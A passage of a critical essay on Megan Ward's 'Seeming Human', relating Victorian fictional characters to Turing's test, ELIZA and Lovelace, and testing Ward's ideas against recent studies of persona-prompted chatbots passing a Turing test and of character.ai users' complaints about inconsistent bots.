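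Much of this fits a symbol system. The seated man and the standing woman matter because of a rule about manners, much as a symbol matters because of the rules for using it. Isabel stores the picture, retrieves it and tries to connect it with what else she knows. She could in principle have worked out the truth from what she knew, and an attentive reader may do so before her.

However, the first step looks more like the perceptron's. Isabel recognises from a pattern of positions and glances that something is wrong, before she has a reason. During the night by the fire she also thinks largely in metaphors, picturing her marriage as a dark house without air, and these are not steps in a proof. It takes both theories to describe how James presents thought, and perhaps this is why Ward puts two models in one chapter.

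If readings like this work, critics can no longer treat represented thought as the part of a novel that a theory of machines cannot explain. But such readings do not show that Isabel seems human because she is routine, predictable or flat. Her habits play little part in the scene, and a mind that works by rules need not be mechanical in Ward's usual sense, since a program can follow rules and still surprise the people who wrote it. The chapter on mind therefore broadens Ward's argument about artificial people but adds little support for her claim about mechanicity.

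Ward ends the book with a six-page epilogue, "How a Machine Thinks . . .". In this title she takes for granted that a machine thinks, an assumption Turing had been careful to avoid, and turns to the question of how. This continues the move in her fourth chapter from outward performance to inner process.

### A reader is not an interrogator

Turing's interrogator does not know which player is the machine, whereas everyone who reads *The Warden* knows that Harding never existed. Trollope even insists on this, assuring readers partway through *Barchester Towers* that Harding's daughter will marry neither of the unsuitable men pursuing her. *Eulogies and Unmarked Graves*, an essay on the Barsetshire novels, quotes James's complaint that Trollope "took a suicidal satisfaction in reminding the reader" that the story was make-believe.

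Ward addresses this difference by writing of the "blatant artifice" of the characters she studies and objecting to critics who forget that characters are not human. *Can Chatbots Be Authentic?* (Ward 2024) similarly argues that authentic relationships with AI will depend on acknowledging its artifice. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA provides evidence for her view. As Rhee recounts, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was only a program, but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

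Reminders that a character is invented can weaken readers' sympathy, though. Colella argues that the narrator's digressions in *Machines Like Me* interrupt sympathy for the robot just as he begins to seem human. Readers' knowledge that characters are invented does little damage to Ward's general argument, but it makes the Turing test a poor model for reading. The Eliza effect better describes Trollope's readers, who are not making a mistake when they care about Harding.

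A more serious problem is that a character cannot answer questions. Turing's interrogator can ask for a sonnet, then a sum, then a chess move. A character with only one idea, like Harold Skimpole in *Bleak House*, who excuses everything by calling himself a child, would soon run out of things to say. A character who is round in Forster's sense would do better in a live test, so the Turing test, taken literally, favours the characters whose dominance Ward wants to reduce. She does not raise this difficulty in the opening pages of her introduction, where she sets out the comparison.

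Novelists can protect flat characters from awkward questions because they write both sides of every conversation. Turing also wrote both sides of his sample dialogue. The New Atlantis objects that his interrogator never follows up an interesting answer. The objection is fair, but it also shows that the sample is closer to a scene in a novel than to a real test.

Ward could partly reply by pointing to ELIZA. Weizenbaum gave the program the role of a therapist who mostly repeats the patient's statements back, so its narrowness seemed to be part of the job. The roles of many of Trollope's flat characters explain their flatness in a similar way, so they can remain convincing under some questioning. Readers wouldn't expect a bishop's wife to discuss chess, for example.

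The last difference is that a narrator can report a character's thoughts, while the interrogator in Turing's game sees only the machine's answers. *Barchester Towers* opens with Archdeacon Grantly at his father's deathbed, asking himself whether he wants the old man to die soon enough for him to become bishop. He would never admit this to a stranger, and reading it does much to make him seem human. The scene does not refute Ward, who allows for represented thought as one technique among several, but a defence of Trollope based on performance alone would leave it out.

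This matters less for Hardy and James, because the researchers in the fourth chapter could look inside their machines. Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared the transcripts with a step-by-step record from a later program, the General Problem Solver. That record is a little like a narrator's report of a character's thoughts, except that Newell and Simon could check it against what real students said. Isabel has no thoughts beyond those James gives her, so only readers can judge whether her night by the fire resembles thinking.

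## How scholars received the book, and how its question passed to chatbots

Scholars in more than one field noticed *Seeming Human*. The British Society for Literature and Science, which awards an annual prize for a book on literature and science, put it on a shortlist of five for work published in 2018 (BSLS, 2019). The others included a study of physics in Virginia Woolf and D. H. Lawrence and one of autism and literary language. John Holmes won with *The Pre-Raphaelites and Science*, according to the University of Birmingham, where he teaches.

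Wilson-Bates reviewed the book for the *Journal of British Studies* in *Megan Ward. Seeming Human* (2019). Cohn cites it in *Virtual Minds, Victorian Novels, and the Question of Modeling* (2020), a review essay about how words on a page come to feel real to readers. The review and citation show that other scholars thought the book worth discussing, but not whether they agreed with it.

Ward's publisher also printed two endorsements. Richard Menke calls the book an "innovative" and "utterly unique" contribution to the long-running revision of ideas about realism. Caroline Levine says it successfully challenges conventional wisdom about historical method, how realist novels represent consciousness, and the relation between humans and machines. Both endorsements are weaker evidence of the book's merit than an independent review would be, because publishers print endorsements to sell books and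 Menke is one of the scholars Ward credits with inspiring her.

### The gendered body and the material body

Steenbergh raises a more pointed objection about sensation and the gendered body in the journal *The Incredible Nineteenth Century*. "Sensation" here means both the physical feelings that Victorians associated with thrillers and the genre named after those feelings. For Steenbergh, being human is something people see and feel on the body, and Victorian society did not grant it equally to everyone.

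Steenbergh reads Miss Temple, the kind and composed teacher in *Jane Eyre*, as the proper Victorian lady of the conduct books, and therefore as a kind of automaton whom Jane learns to copy. Ward's approach would probably treat Miss Temple's regularity as one of the things that make her lifelike, while Steenbergh treats it as the result of discipline, which pushes women towards being less than human. Both could be right if readers found her convincing because they knew women who had to behave like that.

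Part of the criticism is mistaken. Steenbergh says Ward claims that Victorians portrayed their characters as AI, which Ward expressly denies, and Ward's chapter on mind does address the body in discussing sense perception. The point about gender is stronger. Who has to behave mechanically matters for a theory of mechanical character, and neither Ward's chapter titles nor the publisher's summary mentions the question.

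Steenbergh's article also gives Ward some support. It draws on Suzy Anger's work on T. H. Huxley, the Victorian biologist who argued that humans are conscious automata. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. He published this in the 1870s, too late to influence Gaskell, but Anger thinks he was summing up ideas that many people already held. If so, Victorian readers had their own reasons to see something mechanical in ordinary human behaviour, and Ward's comparison is less anachronistic than it looks.

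S. Pearl Brilmyer's *The Science of Character* (2022) offers a rival way to look beyond characters' inner lives. Brilmyer writes about "human objecthood", her term for the physical aspects of existence that people share with animals and things. When George Eliot calls Mr Brooke in *Middlemarch* "glutinous", Brilmyer takes the adjective literally and asks what it means for a character to be made of sticky, pliable stuff. She also argues that novels present characters much as people encounter one another in life, from the outside, as a "nexus of traits".

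Ward could accept that last point almost unchanged. But Brilmyer also claims that fiction can discover how character works in real people, whereas Ward only needs to explain how characters seem real. Brilmyer relies on thinkers of the period, such as John Stuart Mill, who proposed a science of how character forms, so the charge of anachronism hardly applies to her. Her account also handles change better than Ward's. In Hardy's *The Well-Beloved*, three generations of women have the same face but different temperaments, which Brilmyer takes as evidence that character picks up new qualities from its surroundings. Ward needs the stronger kind of feedback, which Wiener called learning, to explain anything similar.

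Jordan Kistler, who reviewed Brilmyer's book for the British Society for Literature and Science, found it a compelling account of a neglected period but not a fully convincing theory of realism, partly because it quotes so little from the novels. Brilmyer also starts in 1870, which leaves out Gaskell and much of Trollope. A critic could use both books without contradiction, Ward's for Archdeacon Grantly and Brilmyer's for Mr Brooke.

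### From Lovelace to the lonely

Ward next looked for a historical connection between Victorian writing and AI. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing answered this remark in his 1950 paper. Researchers who study computer creativity still use "Lovelace objection" for the idea that a machine cannot be intelligent because it only does what its programmers tell it.

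Ward thinks the name is a mistake. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* lists her 2020 chapter as "Victorian Fictions of Computational Creativity", and the chapter's abstract, in ScienceGate's *AI Narratives*, says Lovelace proposed a much subtler idea of human-machine collaboration. Lovelace did imagine the engine composing music once somebody had expressed the relations between musical notes in a form it could use, which may be what Ward has in mind. Ward places Lovelace's notes within Victorian arguments about originality in realist fiction, especially Dickens's and Trollope's uses of mechanicity.

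The chapter supplies a link between Victorian writing and the engineers that the introduction to *Seeming Human* lacked, since Turing discussed Lovelace by name. But he was responding to her comment on a calculating machine, not to a technique for making characters lifelike. The chapter also changes the question from whether a machine can seem human to whether it can make something new.

In *Can Chatbots Be Authentic?*, Ward returns to the subject of seeming human, this time in chatbots that people use for company. She begins with the Eliza effect. The sociologist Sherry Turkle called the invention of ELIZA a "crisis of authenticity". Turkle worried that people would accept a simulated relationship in place of a real one, making them vulnerable to whoever controlled the program and less able to connect with other people.

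Ward asks why ELIZA's users in the 1960s felt that someone was there when they saw only text, without a voice or handwriting. She argues that they must already have learned to treat text alone as a sign of a person, and that this began with the telegraph, which first let people chat in real time at a distance.

Her main example is *Wired Love*, an 1879 novel by Ella Cheever Thayer about two telegraph operators, Nathalie and Clem, who fall in love over the wire. Halfway through, a man with greasy hair and cheap cologne turns up at Nathalie's office and says he is Clem, and she can't connect him with the words she has come to love. He is actually a jealous operator who has been listening in. The real Clem is as elegant as his messages. Ward thinks the trick depends on readers who were both distrustful of and enchanted by conversation without bodies. The lovers give up the wire for meeting face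 to face, but Thayer ends the book in Morse code.

One popular novel can't show how people at MIT reacted to a program almost ninety years later. Most of ELIZA's users had also grown up with letters and telephones, and Ward does not separate the telegraph's effect from the effects of those. Her claim is plausible as a history of expectations, but because it is causal, it needs more evidence than the interpretive claim at the centre of *Seeming Human*.

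She then compares two recent ideas of what would make a chatbot authentic. In a 2018 study of customer-service bots, authenticity meant appearing human. In a 2023 study of companion chatbots, it depended more on whether the bot would develop in its own way through talking with its user. Ward prefers the second idea and calls such authenticity "a new original", which recalls her description of fictional characters in *Seeming Human*. She concludes that relationships with AI should acknowledge its artifice instead of standing in for human ones. This extends the book's advice to critics to people who use chatbots. The stakes are higher for these users because a company may profit if a lonely person forgets that the chatbot is artificial.

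More recently, Ward has turned to women's writing. According to the notice for her Iowa State University lecture of 15 October 2026, *The Romance of Technology*, the style of chatbots goes back to the fictional diary of the eighteenth century, which was intimate, feminine and unfolded in real time. Her modern example is *Go Ask Alice*, which was presented as the real diary of a fifteen-year-old drug user but was written by an adult, Beatrice Sparks. Ward calls the result a public fantasy posing as private feelings, and "a longstanding art of womanhood". She is also finishing *Chatbots in Love*, a book of essays on how the desire for intimacy has both driven and limited the creation of AI.

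The lecture partly answers Steenbergh's objection by putting gender at the centre of the history. It also qualifies the 2018 book, which the notice does not mention. A diary, even a fake one, works by appearing to reveal somebody's private thoughts. If chatbots owe their style to diaries, they seem human partly through a display of inner life, the technique whose dominance *Seeming Human* set out to reduce.

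### A Turing test with a stock character

Researchers can now use chatbots to check some of this against how people behave. Neither of the following studies was designed to test Ward's theory, and the researchers don't compare their findings with her argument.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. They ran the experiment on two groups, undergraduates and people recruited online. A participant guessing at random would pick the program as the human half the time.

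Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Persona? | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
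| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked the real person as the human in 27% of games. They could not reliably tell LLaMa with the persona from a human. When the models played without it, judges picked the real person in most games, although the models had the same knowledge and goal.

This supports Ward's reading of Turing. The persona is flat in Forster's sense, and it roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success. Telling the model to seem human in general helped much less than telling it to seem like a familiar type. The judges' explanations also support her reading, because they mostly concerned a witness's style and manner and less often its knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that with the right prompts the models can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" as people.

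The result also weakens the objection that a flat character would soon fail under questioning. It might well fail in an hour, but these judges had five minutes, and many made small talk. Like ELIZA's therapist, a shy teenager who gives short answers doesn't arouse much suspicion.

But the persona changed several things at once, so its slang and informality may explain the result, rather than its being a recognisable type. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving one model a stock character and another an eccentric one, both with the same casual style. The study also provides little evidence about predictability over time, which matters more for Ward's second chapter and is hard to observe in five minutes.

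### Chatbots that slip out of character

*Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026) discusses longer relationships with chatbots. Bell studied character.ai, a platform where people invent characters or copy existing ones and talk to them. From June to August 2024, she followed its Reddit forum, which had more than 2.6 million users, without announcing herself. She closely analysed the wording of posts, focusing on those that attracted the most attention. She also tried some of the characters herself, including a "Wise Old Man" who greeted her as "kiddo" and stayed wise and slightly patronising throughout.

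Inconsistent characters were one of the most common complaints. A user whose post drew 41 comments described villains who developed a conscience as soon as someone said they were sad, and calm characters who turned violent over a harmless joke. "Seriously, who reacts like that in real life?" the user asked. Bell explains the irritation with earlier research, which found that readers infer stable traits from what a character does, much as they do with people. They can't do this when the character keeps changing.

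This complaint supports Ward's claim about predictability more directly than anything else in either study. These users wanted characters to be more predictable so that they could believe in them as people. But the same user also complained that the bots used filler, copied whoever was talking to them and reacted only to "basic keywords". That behavior is predictable too, and it made the bots feel like machines. The user seems to have wanted a steady character who still responded to the situation. A convincing villain, for example, might notice that someone was sad and exploit it.

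Users also judged copies of existing characters by whether they matched the original, which Bell calls a "transmimetic" response. As her own test case, she talked to a version of Pip from the cartoon *South Park*, who is based on the hero of Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The bot was polite and consistent, but it described Estella as "a sweet girl", which she is in neither the cartoon nor the novel.

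In other posts, users suspected that a human was writing the character's words, a response Bell calls "hypermimetic". One user was deep in a role-play when the character said "wait what", and concluded that a real person had been typing all along. Another found the bots so convincing that they sent the same message to one character from several phones, and decided from the replies that no human was writing them.

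Stepping out of character could therefore make the character less believable, but it could also make users think a person was behind it. Bell builds on work that helps explain this. Wilde distinguishes the Eliza effect, an emotional response to the technology itself, from a "character effect", in which people knowingly imagine a fictional person. Blom argues that users of voice assistants treat them as having human intentions while knowing that they are software. Bernini argues that chatbot users know they are the only human in the conversation and partly forget it. In Wilde's terms, Trollope's readers experience the character effect, while someone who suspects a hidden typist no longer does.

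Bell's evidence slightly complicates Wilde's scheme. Wilde expected users to distinguish the language model from the part it plays. Bell found that they often separated the "bot" from the character, but blamed the bot as if it were a careless actor who had forgotten the role. They left the model that predicts the words out of their explanations.

The distinction between character and performer matters to Ward's argument because consistent habits make a character plausible, while an unexpected lapse may be better at persuading people that a mind is present. Readers of novels rarely have to choose between these, because they know that a human being wrote the book. Ward's theory was about characters, and Bell's evidence suggests that it works less well as an explanation of why people come to believe that a machine is somebody.

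Bell shows that these reactions occur, but not how often they occur. People who post on a fan forum are likely to be unusually keen or unusually annoyed, and she could not see the conversations they described.

Her findings also raise a problem for Ward's hope that AI companionship will be openly artificial. Every conversation on character.ai carried a reminder that everything characters say is made up, but some users still asked whether they had been talking to a real person. In late 2024, the company replaced the reminder with a longer one stating that the chatbot is not a real person.
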